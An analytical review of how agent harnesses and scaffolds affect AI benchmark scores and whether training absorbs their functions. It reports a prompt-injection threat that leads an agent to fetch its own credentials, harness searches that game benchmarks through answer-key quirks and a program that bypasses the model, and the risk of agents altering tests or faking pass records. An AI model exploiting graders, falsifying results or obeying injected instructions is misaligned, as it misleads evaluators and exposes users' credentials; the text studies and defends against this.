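On the SWE-bench leaderboard, advanced harnesses improve on mini-SWE-agent more for weaker models than for stronger ones, but the gain doesn't fall steadily as models improve. *Beyond the Model (2026)* suggests that a model can be too weak to use a complex harness reliably, or strong enough to solve most tasks without it, so the largest gains would lie somewhere in between.

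Lower-tier models are also usually smaller, so comparing them with frontier models mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. A cleaner test would put one model into both scaffolds before and after agentic reinforcement learning and compute

D = G(θ_before) − G(θ_after)

A positive D would mean that training had reduced the model's need for the scaffold. Zhao and colleagues' legal experiment found a positive D. Their harness raised the original Qwen3-8B's score by 4.9 points but lowered the trained model's score by 1.1, so D was 6.0. However, they had trained the model specifically to reproduce that harness, and nobody has published the same four scores for a frontier model.

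### The 28-point gap on GAIA

The largest gap in a preregistered comparison comes from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second had a planner divide up the task, an actor carry out the parts and a rater review progress. The third had the model write a whole plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

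On the 86 questions at the harder level, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, the prediction held at the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. At the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest of the three gained the most. GPT-5.5's gap there was only 6 points.

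Three features of the experiment make the 28 points hard to interpret. The first is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two had both. Models in ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per question at the harder level, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 in the others. Browsing pages may take more steps than searching, whatever the workflow.

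Starace also ran the models with reasoning switched off to save money, although the preregistered plan was to leave it on. This matters more for a test of absorption than the tools do. A trained model does much of its planning in its reasoning text, so without it, a scaffold's separate planning step gives the model back a place to plan. The experiment can therefore show that planning helps on hard questions, but not that a model with its normal reasoning needs a scaffold to plan.

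Some attempts also failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the connecting software couldn't read, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. Opus's gap is 14 points if these attempts count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the fault has nothing to do with the workflow. But the error came from fetching web pages, so it may have been more common on questions that need many pages. If those questions are also harder, leaving out the failed attempts overstates the structured scaffolds' accuracy, and the true gap is somewhere between the two figures.

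Starace considers the comparison between the two structured scaffolds the clean one because they had identical tools. At the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. At the easier level, Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its best scaffold. So how the work is organised can change scores by 10 points or more even with the same tools, at least when reasoning is off. A weak model that must follow its own bad plan may do worse than one with no plan.

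### When a harness and a model don't fit

A different kind of gap appears when a model can't work properly with a harness's interface. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares complete harnesses on office and software tasks, such as reconciling records or updating a spreadsheet and the report based on it. The first version, from May 2026, had 106 tasks, and its six harnesses scored between 52.4 and 76.2 with the same models. The October revision has 300 tasks, seven harnesses and ten models, and the harness averages range only from 59.7 to 66.3. Because both the tasks and the set of harnesses changed, the first version's 23.8-point range is not a stable estimate of how much the choice of harness affects scores.

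Within nine of the ten models in the revised version, the best and worst harnesses differ by 5.0 to 9.5 points on the 274 tasks without images. Some of this is noise, because each combination ran only once and the gap is between the highest and lowest of seven scores. If reruns of one harness vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what the rerun experiment on SWE-bench found, seven equally good harnesses would still show an average gap of

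2.7 × 1.5 ≈ 4 points

where 2.7 is the expected range of seven random draws, in standard deviations. With the three GPT-5.6 models, Nanobot always came last, and the other six harnesses were within 2.6 to 3.3 points of one another. Codex, the models' own harness, placed fifth or sixth out of seven with all three.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Goose isn't a bad harness in general. If models and harnesses contributed separately to the score, the expected result for this pair would be Qwen's average plus Goose's average minus the overall average:

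52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 ≈ 50

The actual score was about 24 points lower. Harness-Bench traces breakdowns in Qwen's runs to problems with tool compatibility and with turning reasoning into finished files. Liu and Han found a smaller gap with the same model, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. This gap coincided with responses that were cut off at the output limit and that OpenCode didn't continue.

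How well researchers connect a harness to the benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, using the same model and main harness. A gap like this is evidence of the adapter's effect, not of planning that the model has yet to learn.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, show that this sensitivity still exists among frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The weights were the same in both setups, so they can't explain the 29.7-point difference. If the adapted setup supplied a strategy for the puzzles, the result would be evidence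 against absorption. If it only let the model keep more of its earlier work or use a more familiar format, the model had already learned the strategy and the standard setup interfered with its use. The two scores alone can't distinguish these cases, but they show that 70.3% was well below the most this model could do.

### Tools, context and computing power

Some of the largest gains come from giving a model any tools. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares models that answer directly with the same models in various harnesses, on tasks with long inputs. On one task, finding the odd one out in a large set of memos, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the problems when it answered directly and 100% in mini-SWE-agent. That harness prescribes almost no workflow, so the gain must come mostly from the shell, which lets the model search and process text by program instead of reading it all in one pass.

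In the same harness, the same model's score fell from 58% to 42% on another task, searching for solutions that satisfy a set of constraints. In OpenCode, its score on finding pairs of equivalent programs fell from 44% to 0%. Even a frontier model can choose a worse method because a tool is available. Knowing when not to use the shell would be a skill learned in training.

The weaker Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5% overall on the benchmark with its best harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 60% to 68%. Weaker models also benefited more from elaborate harnesses in Freehand, but both harnesses there had a shell, so that comparison tested the presets. The baseline here had no tools, so the gains mainly show how much running programs helps a weaker model.

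Internet access can also affect scores much more than the harness does. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could reach the internet, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the official fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. With the network open, the scores would have mostly measured the agents' ability to find the answer online.

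Context management matters most when the context window is small relative to the task. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis in which a package for managing context nearly doubled the score of a small model with a window of only 20,000 tokens. Mini-SWE-agent has no such package and still matched Claude Code on software repairs, presumably because most repairs, unlike tasks lasting several days, fit into a modern context window.

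The effect of extra computing power is harder to separate from the effect of workflow. Triframe has the model generate several proposals for each action, which gives it more chances to find a good one, and adds a procedure for choosing between them. To isolate the effect of the procedure, an evaluator would have to give the simple loop the same computing budget, for instance by running it several times and letting the model choose among the results. METR gave both scaffolds the same token limit, but one may still have used more tokens than the other.

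### Similar scores at different costs

Scaffolds can change how many tokens a model uses even when they hardly change its score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and with so few tasks most of these differences could be due to chance. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used roughly 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000.

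The three harnesses used nearly the same system prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of elaborate instructions. It tests their other differences, such as their tools, what they load in advance, and how they retry. These differences also affected how the agents failed. Goose more often stopped without a solution, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A person supervising the agent would have to watch for different problems in each harness, even though the success rates were similar.

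The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure comes to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, which is very little for a program that must resend its instructions and history to the model on every call. Its counter may leave out some of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention accounting differences as a possible cause, although they consider the ratio robust. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose. Such errors are easy to make. *Harness or Model?* (2026) had to recalculate all its costs because its software had used one harness's method of counting cached tokens for three different harnesses.

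The ratios are smaller when measured in money, partly because providers charge less for cached text. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, which covers 22 harnesses, five models and 27,280 runs, reports ratios from 1.8 to 5.0, depending on the model. A harness with a short prompt isn't always cheaper, because sending less text per step may lead the model to take more steps.

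These costs affect measured capability whenever an evaluator sets a budget. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of its attempts, and one harness costs twice as much per attempt as another. A budget that pays for one attempt in the expensive harness pays for two in the cheap one, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to

1 − 0.6² = 64%

The real gain would usually be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded. But where a test can check the result automatically, the same model can still achieve considerably more for the same money in one harness than in another, even if both have the same success rate per attempt.

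## What stays outside the weights, and scaffolds that models write

Even a scaffold that prescribes no workflow, such as Freehand, has to run the model's commands and store the history. Whether training can take over a scaffold's function depends on whether that function gives the model guidance, records or affordances.

Guidance, meaning the workflow and the written reminders, works only by making some outputs more likely. Different weights can have the same effect without the extra text.

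Records are lists such as the files an agent has read or the claims it has checked. Everything in them is already in the full history, so a model could learn to reconstruct them on every call. But a few lines of code can keep such a list exactly, with very little computation, and a person can read it.

Affordances have to come from outside the model, because it only produces text, its weights are older than today's test results, and it keeps nothing between calls. It can learn to use fewer tokens, but whoever runs the processors sets the limit.

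Credentials and permissions are less obvious cases, because training could imitate both. A model could memorise a password, but then anyone with access to the model might extract it, and changing the password would mean retraining. A model can also learn not to edit the test folder, but this only makes an edit unlikely, while making the folder read-only blocks it whatever the model outputs.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a hosted service that separates the harness, the session history, the credentials and the code that Claude writes. In an earlier design, these all shared one container. A crash destroyed the session, and an attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read only had to get it to look up the credentials in its own environment. Credentials with narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but that relied on an assumption about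 what Claude couldn't do with them. Anthropic instead moved the credentials out of the container, a separation that matters more as models become more capable. Calls to many outside services now go through a proxy, which fetches the credential from a vault without exposing it to the harness. The session history is also stored separately, so a new harness can resume after a crash, and Claude can reread material that compaction removed from its context.

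### Harness-1 and the case for outside records

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harness-1* that reinforcement learning shouldn't have to teach record-keeping. In many search agents, the model works from a growing transcript and must remember what it has seen, which documents are useful and which claims it has checked. If the final selection of documents is wrong, a single reward doesn't show whether the model searched badly, forgot something it had found or failed to check it. If code keeps the records instead, the reward depends more directly on the model's search decisions.

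Their agent, a model with 20 billion weights, collects up to 30 documents for another model to answer from. The harness stores the full text of every document found, the search history, the remaining budget and the result of each check. It also scans documents for names and dates and shows which documents share them, which makes it easy to spot a single document that mentions Brussels, 1878 and the Grande Synagogue. After the first successful search, it adds the top eight results to the selection so that the model has a draft to edit. The model decides what to search for, which documents to keep, which claims to check and when to stop.

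Training began with imitation of 899 recordings by GPT-5.4 from four kinds of source, then continued with reinforcement learning on company filings. The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that reach the final selection, averaged over four benchmarks related to the training data and four unrelated ones.

| Agent | Related benchmarks | Unrelated benchmarks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
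| Harness-1 (20 billion weights) | 71.3 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) | 54.7 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| Context-1 (20 billion) | 62.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Search-R1 (32 billion) | 17.6 | 40.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 76.4 |

Harness-1 beat the other small agents and came close to a much larger model. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that its lead over Context-1 doubles on unrelated benchmarks, and they attribute this to Harness-1 learning general operations on the records instead of facts about one field. But its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 16.6 points to 6.2 on the same benchmarks, so whether the lead grows depends on which agent it is compared with.

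The harness accounts for only part of the lead. It raised recall by about 4 points over Context-1's harness when both used the same language model. When the researchers switched off all its mechanisms on 100 test questions, the trained model's recall fell from 0.584 to 0.513. But this model had trained with the records, so some of that drop may come from a mismatch between training and testing, like the one May and colleagues found with persistent variables. To show that outside records are better than learned ones, the researchers would need a second copy of the model with the same training but only a transcript to work from.

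The model also had to learn to use the records. Without a reward for using a variety of tools, it issued many searches but neglected to select and check documents, and recall levelled off at about 0.53, compared with about 0.60 with the reward. Keeping records outside the model therefore means it doesn't have to learn to keep them itself, but it must still learn to use them, which is probably easier.

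### What Anthropic dropped and kept

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of designing harnesses for long-running applications. Its premise is that each part of a harness is there because a developer assumed the model would fail at something without it, and that these assumptions go out of date.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineer removed the resets.

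The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. Without the harness, Opus 4.5 produced one whose games didn't respond to the controls. With it, the model produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

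After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious application without it. The evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint. It was unnecessary for features that the model handled reliably, but it still found gaps in harder work. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button changed state without capturing any sound.

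Anthropic also found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The evaluator still needed several rounds of prompt changes, because Claude at first identified real faults but approved the work anyway.

The evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, without repeated runs or a common score. It also can't show whether reinforcement learning or some other difference between the models made a component unnecessary. The engineer was careful, though, to remove only one part at a time in later versions, because cutting many at once had lowered the quality without making clear which part mattered.

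Sang and colleagues claim that the system layer, the software around the model, is moving from compensating for the model's weaknesses to supporting it. This fits the resets and sprints, which compensated for weaknesses and are now gone, and the event log and credential vault, which support the model and have grown. The evaluator fits less well because it still compensates for a weakness, though now only on harder tasks.

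Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, draw a similar distinction by task length. On short tasks, extra structure mainly helps weaker models, but on long ones, tracking progress and checking results can help strong models finish work they otherwise couldn't. They count repository-scale software work as long. Liu and Han, however, found almost no difference between Claude Code and a bare loop on repository repairs, so what counts as long has probably changed.

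### A search loop for harnesses

If the right scaffold changes with every model, developers have a reason to automate its design. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) applies Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent rewrites the harness while the weights stay fixed. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the tasks came from a legal benchmark in which an agent reads a set of documents and writes, for instance, a contract or a memo. Another model grades the result against a long list of criteria, but reads only files in the output folder that have the exact requested name.

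In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the code, scores and records of earlier attempts and forms a hypothesis about a recurring failure. It then copies the best harness so far and adds one mechanism. In one round, it found that DeepSeek wrote long documents in pieces and that each piece overwrote the last, so the grader received only the ending. Opus wrote code that reassembled the document from the record of what DeepSeek had written. On a task to draft a compliance manual, this raised the share of criteria met from 46.5% to 92.1%.

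An ordinary program then runs the candidate three times on each of 24 development tasks and calculates

score = p + 0.5 f − 0.005 m

where p is the share of all criteria met, f is the share of attempts that met every criterion, and m is the average number of tokens used, in millions. The candidate becomes the new best harness only if its score is at least 0.01 higher than the current one. Otherwise the old harness stays, and the failed idea remains in the records for later rounds.

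This margin is narrow. Hugging Face puts the noise in a three-run average at about 0.8 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of

0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.1 points

An edit with no effect would pass almost one time in five, at least when compared against a harness that hadn't scored high by luck, so the held-out test is essential. On 100 tasks that the loop never used, the share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, compared with a rise from 63.1% to 83.3% on the development tasks, so most of the improvement carried over. The share of tasks completed in full rose only from 0% to 5%.

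Five of the six best harnesses added code instead of prompt text, and the largest single gain came from putting finished documents where the grader could find them. One harness from midway through the search also raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a related model, by 14.4 points, but it raised the score of Nemotron-3 Ultra, from another model family, by only 0.4. The code prevented some of Nemotron's crashes, but the prompts tuned for DeepSeek made Nemotron worse at tasks it could already do. Gains from the search eventually levelled off. On one tax task, the model kept missing about 30 of 107 criteria, mostly because of shallow calculations and imprecise citations, which file handling can't fix.

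Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to recognise this point. If the model identifies the right change but the editing tool rejects its format, the problem is in the harness. If the tools work and every attempted change is still wrong, the problem is probably in the model, and further changes to the harness would waste effort.

In that loop, a stronger model wrote the improvements. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model improves its own harness. The system groups failed attempts by cause, the model proposes several small edits, and a program tests each edit on two sets of tasks. The program accepts an edit only if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. The model sees records from only one of the sets.

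All three models improved on all three benchmarks. GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld's simulated apps, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.0% to 36.7% on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. Neither set is a true final test, because the acceptance rule used both and rejected any edit that reduced measured success on the hidden set.

Many of the accepted edits on Terminal-Bench added guidance for the model. For MiniMax M2.5, they included an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning after 50 tool messages that the model seemed stuck. For Qwen, they included a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. Reinforcement learning could have put these habits into the weights, so the same behaviour can be added to the model through training or to the scaffold through search.

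### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

SIA, a system by Hebbar and colleagues, can change both a model's scaffold and its weights. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the records and chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights, or train an adapter for it with reinforcement learning. In all three published experiments, Claude edited the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training the adapter.

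| Task and measure | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | Scaffold and weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming criminal charges, % correct | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| GPU program, speed relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.14 | 14.0 |
| Cleaning up gene data, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that scaffold edits change how a model searches and acts, while training adds knowledge that no scaffold could supply. The GPU result fits this best, since training made a large difference where scaffold edits had achieved little. The gene-data result is weaker evidence because the improvement came from two lines of code that rounded estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, which anyone could have written into the scaffold. For the criminal charges, the paper describes running the model's programs on the test cases during training, so 70.1% isn't a clean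 measure of performance on new cases. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with training alone.

Hebbar and colleagues warn that combining the two methods could produce a scaffold and weights that score well together but fail when either changes. Both methods optimize the same automatic score, and each adapts to the other's current state. The scaffold may exploit quirks of the current weights, while the weights learn from attempts in a scaffold that will soon change.

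*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, builds harnesses from standard parts that an automatic editor can add, remove or replace. Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, editing the harness raised scores by an average of 14.5 points. The weakest model gained the most; on the household game ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, compared with 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The system then trains the model on the attempts it collected while editing the harness. These attempts come from successive versions of the harness, so the model can learn strategies that an earlier version had to supply. Training the model as well added 4.7 points to the gain from editing the harness alone.

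### The same computing power, spent on more attempts

A harness search runs the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts help even if the harness never changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, first published in July 2026) therefore gave several methods comparable budgets of five attempts per task. It tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. In the first column, the model had to judge its own work. In the second, it received test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

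| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the previous attempt | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Trying to improve a shared harness did worse than a single attempt in the original harness when no tests were available (the single attempt solved 68.2% of tasks), and worse than both kinds of repeated attempt when tests were available. Revising the harness separately for each task came closer, but on average it wasn't the best method with or without tests.

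A shared harness could still be the better choice if it kept helping on later tasks, because developers run the search only once. Wang and colleagues checked this by searching on 45 tasks, selecting a harness on ten more and testing it on the remaining 34. The original and selected harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

This conflicts with the large held-out gain in the legal experiment, but the starting points were very different. A shell is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve, whereas the legal harness was losing finished work. Hugging Face also used a stronger model to write the edits and ran 22 rounds. But it didn't compare its result with using the same budget for repeated attempts, so some of the gain might have been possible without a new harness.

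Wang and colleagues found much larger benefits in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules of unfamiliar visual puzzles, they let the model write notes, instructions and tools for itself during play. Within the same limit of 2,000 actions, Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Notes alone raised Opus's score to only 59.3, so the rest of the gain came from the other changes, including programs for comparing images and marking routes. Writing a harness seems most useful when the task is unfamiliar, provides frequent feedback and lasts long enough for the model to benefit from a new tool.

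### Where the skill lies when a model writes the program

A higher score after a harness search can also come from shortcuts. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain into three parts. Let H₀ be the original harness and Ĥ the one that the search produced. H₀⁺ is the original with as much computing power as Ĥ uses, and Ĥ⁻ is the new harness without the shortcuts that a reviewer could find. With S as the score,

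T = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ⁻)

G = S(Ĥ⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

The total gain is the sum of the gain from extra computing power, the gain from fitting the benchmark's peculiarities, and whatever remains. Across 21 experiments with a significant improvement, fitting the benchmark's peculiarities accounted for an average of 54% of the gain, and extra computing power for 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on real improvement, since the reviewer may have missed some shortcuts.

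In one mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search had an option stating that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and three different search methods produced harnesses that exploited this. Testing on fresh questions didn't expose the trick because many of them had the same option. With one of these harnesses, a very small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 fresh questions that had the option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

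In the most extreme case, on ALFWorld, Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line harness for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. The harness contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It solved every task in the search set without calling the Qwen model.

That score should not be credited to Qwen, because Qwen never ran. When the program runs, all the skill is in its code, but the knowledge in that code came from Opus, which may have known the benchmark from its own training. Hebbar and colleagues' scaffold for criminal charges is a milder case, in which some of the skill was in a conventional text classifier, a second and much simpler trained model inside the scaffold.

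The legal harness is close to the opposite. Its code puts a memo in the right folder but contains no legal knowledge, so the memo is only as good as DeepSeek's analysis. In Self-Harness, the model had enough knowledge in its weights to work out from its failures that it should create the output file early, but it needed the scaffold to make it do this habitually.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by changing one part at a time. If the program scores as well with a weaker model, or with none, the skill is in the program. If the original model can write an equally good program when it has a shell and enough time, the ability to write such a program is in its weights, even though a test in a fixed harness wouldn't show it.

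A model that can rewrite its scaffold can also rewrite any restriction the scaffold contains, so the part that enforces permissions has to stay out of the model's reach, even if the model writes the rest. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the grading program and the logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that the model can't change the test or fake a record of passing it. Zhang and colleagues limited edits to a single definition file and kept the evaluator fixed.

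## Whether training restores or blurs the line between capability and scaffolding

As training moves planning and self-correction into the model's weights, an evaluator can learn less by reading the scaffold. From this, researchers have variously concluded that training has restored, blurred, or moved the line between model and scaffold.

The argument that training restores the line starts from Sang and colleagues' definition of a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ. If the weights choose every action, no programmer's workflow affects the score, so an evaluator can reduce the scaffold to a loop and a shell and treat the result as a measurement of the model itself. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" setting works this way, and according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. The best evidence for this view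 is Liu and Han's finding of an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

The HAL team came to nearly the opposite view after Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in the team's standard scaffold. If training fits a model's weights to particular tool names, formats and histories, it blurs the line between capability and scaffolding, and a score describes the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing* goes further and argues that a benchmark score is well defined only as a fact about an agent, though people also read it as a fact about a model or about the field's progress. The paper reasons that the model learns about the task and its own mistakes only through what the harness returns.

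The line could be redrawn to separate skill from access. Training puts the skill of finding a leap-year error and the habit of writing edits in a certain format into the weights, but it can't put write permission, a network connection or an hour of computing time there. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes close to this position. It says that a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, but that affordances partly determine how close the system gets to it. For example, a system without access to email can't exercise its ability to use email.

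### What the identity leaves out

The identity π_agent ≡ π_θ describes how an agent chooses its actions. Whether the actions succeed also depends on the harness and the environment. In the notation of the first section, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | C(s_t)) · U(o_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Training changes only the policy, π_θ. If C leaves out the error message, the same policy has to make another call to find it. The policy can't repair the date function if U blocks writes to the folder.

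A bare loop therefore fixes C and U at particular values instead of removing them. The model sees everything so far and has a shell, which suits some models and tasks better than others. METR saw this when it reviewed failed attempts by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed affordances that the agent didn't have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, so part of what had looked like missing ability was due to faulty tasks or missing access.

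METR warns that this correction is biased because METR examined only failures. But the same correction raised GPT-5's estimate by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. This supports a weaker version of the view that training restores the line, in which a bare loop can rank models even though it doesn't measure any model's full ability. That holds only if the loop suits the models about equally well.

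### How much of a score belongs to the pair

*Stop Comparing* proposes a way to check. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. Over a set of models and harnesses, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The first part comes from differences between models, averaged over harnesses, and the second from differences between harnesses, averaged over models. The interaction is the part that depends on the specific combination of model and harness. The paper's thesis is that when frontier models of similar ability work on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters at least as much as the choice of model.

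The variance in CORE-Bench scores for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 splits into 49 for models, 42 for harnesses and 132 for the interaction between them, so the interaction accounts for 59% of the total. Adding Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 changes the parts to 56, 53 and 67, and the interaction's share falls to 38%. The shares therefore depend heavily on which models and harnesses are sampled. Some of the variance attributed to the interaction is also due to chance.

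The paper's own evidence includes results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, a spread of 4.9 points. Moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice that spread. But six leading models are bound to score close together. The thesis covers only comparable models, and this restriction partly explains why changing the scaffold has a larger effect than changing the model.

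This also explains why studies disagree about rankings. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the ranking of agents stayed stable as scaffolds changed, but predictions of their exact scores got worse. A scaffold effect of 10 points can reverse the order of two models that are 5 points apart, but not two that are 40 points apart. Rankings of models with similar scores are therefore much less reliable than comparisons of this year's models with those of three years ago.

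The theoretical part of *Stop Comparing* claims too much when it assigns error recovery and coherence over long tasks to the harness and denies that they are properties of the policy. Yu and colleagues' model became better at recovering from failed commands when reinforcement learning changed its weights. The harness has to return the error message before the model can respond to it, but how the model responds depends on its training.

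### Skills that need an interface

A model that fails outside its usual harness may still have the skill, because every ability depends on some conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a machine-learning system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In this sense, a model that writes the correct test command in a format the harness can't parse has "tried", and would have succeeded with a different parser.

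The account still needs a rule for which conditions count. If any conditions are allowed, the tiny Qwen model in Ding and colleagues' experiment would count as able to play the household game ALFWorld, because a program solved the game without ever calling the model.

One workable test is whether the changed part of the harness gives the model information about the task. Accepting another tool-call format adds no information about how dates work, so if that change restores the score, the skill was in the weights and the interface was blocking it. If the score recovers only when the prompt includes a reminder to clean the soap before putting it away, the harness was supplying part of the skill. The small SkillRL model, which did badly without its library of advice, is an example.

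The rule can also give a mixed result. Preserving the variables of May and colleagues' agent restored only a little of its lost quality, apparently because the agent hadn't learned to resume an interrupted inspection. The interface had also kept the agent from using a different skill that it did have.

So the HAL team's observation about coupling can be correct without settling where a skill is, because a score can depend on both the model and the harness even when the ability behind it lies in the weights. Training in a loop makes the source of the agent's decisions clearer, since fewer of them come from a programmer. It also makes a single score harder to interpret, because the weights now contain habits that suit some harnesses and not others. The redrawn line accounts for both effects but leaves skill and habit mixed on the model's side. An evaluator can separate them only by changing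 the harness and comparing the results.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Apollo Research worked out a vocabulary for such questions in 2023, when scaffolds still did much of the planning. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its present affordances to obtain more. In symbols,

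contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Apollo Research's example is a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. The sum is outside its contextual capabilities and inside its reachable ones, because the model can find an online calculator. In the date bug, a model with read-only access has the repair among its absolute capabilities. If it can ask the user for write permission and get it, the repair is reachable too.

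Apollo Research applies these terms to systems, and a system includes its prompts, so the same weights can have different absolute capabilities with different prompts. If a model plans only when its prompt requires a plan, training it to plan without that prompt gives the bare model a capability that previously belonged to the prompted system, but the prompted system gains nothing. Training can also teach a procedure that no practical prompt would have brought out, like the shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, and then every system built on the new weights gains it.

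Absorption makes an agent's existing affordances more useful without giving it a new password or server. For example, a model that can plan for two hours can do more with a shell than one that loses track after five commands. The agent's contextual capabilities can therefore grow while its permissions stay the same. A company that reviews an agent only when someone asks for wider access would miss this growth, so replacing the model should also prompt a review.

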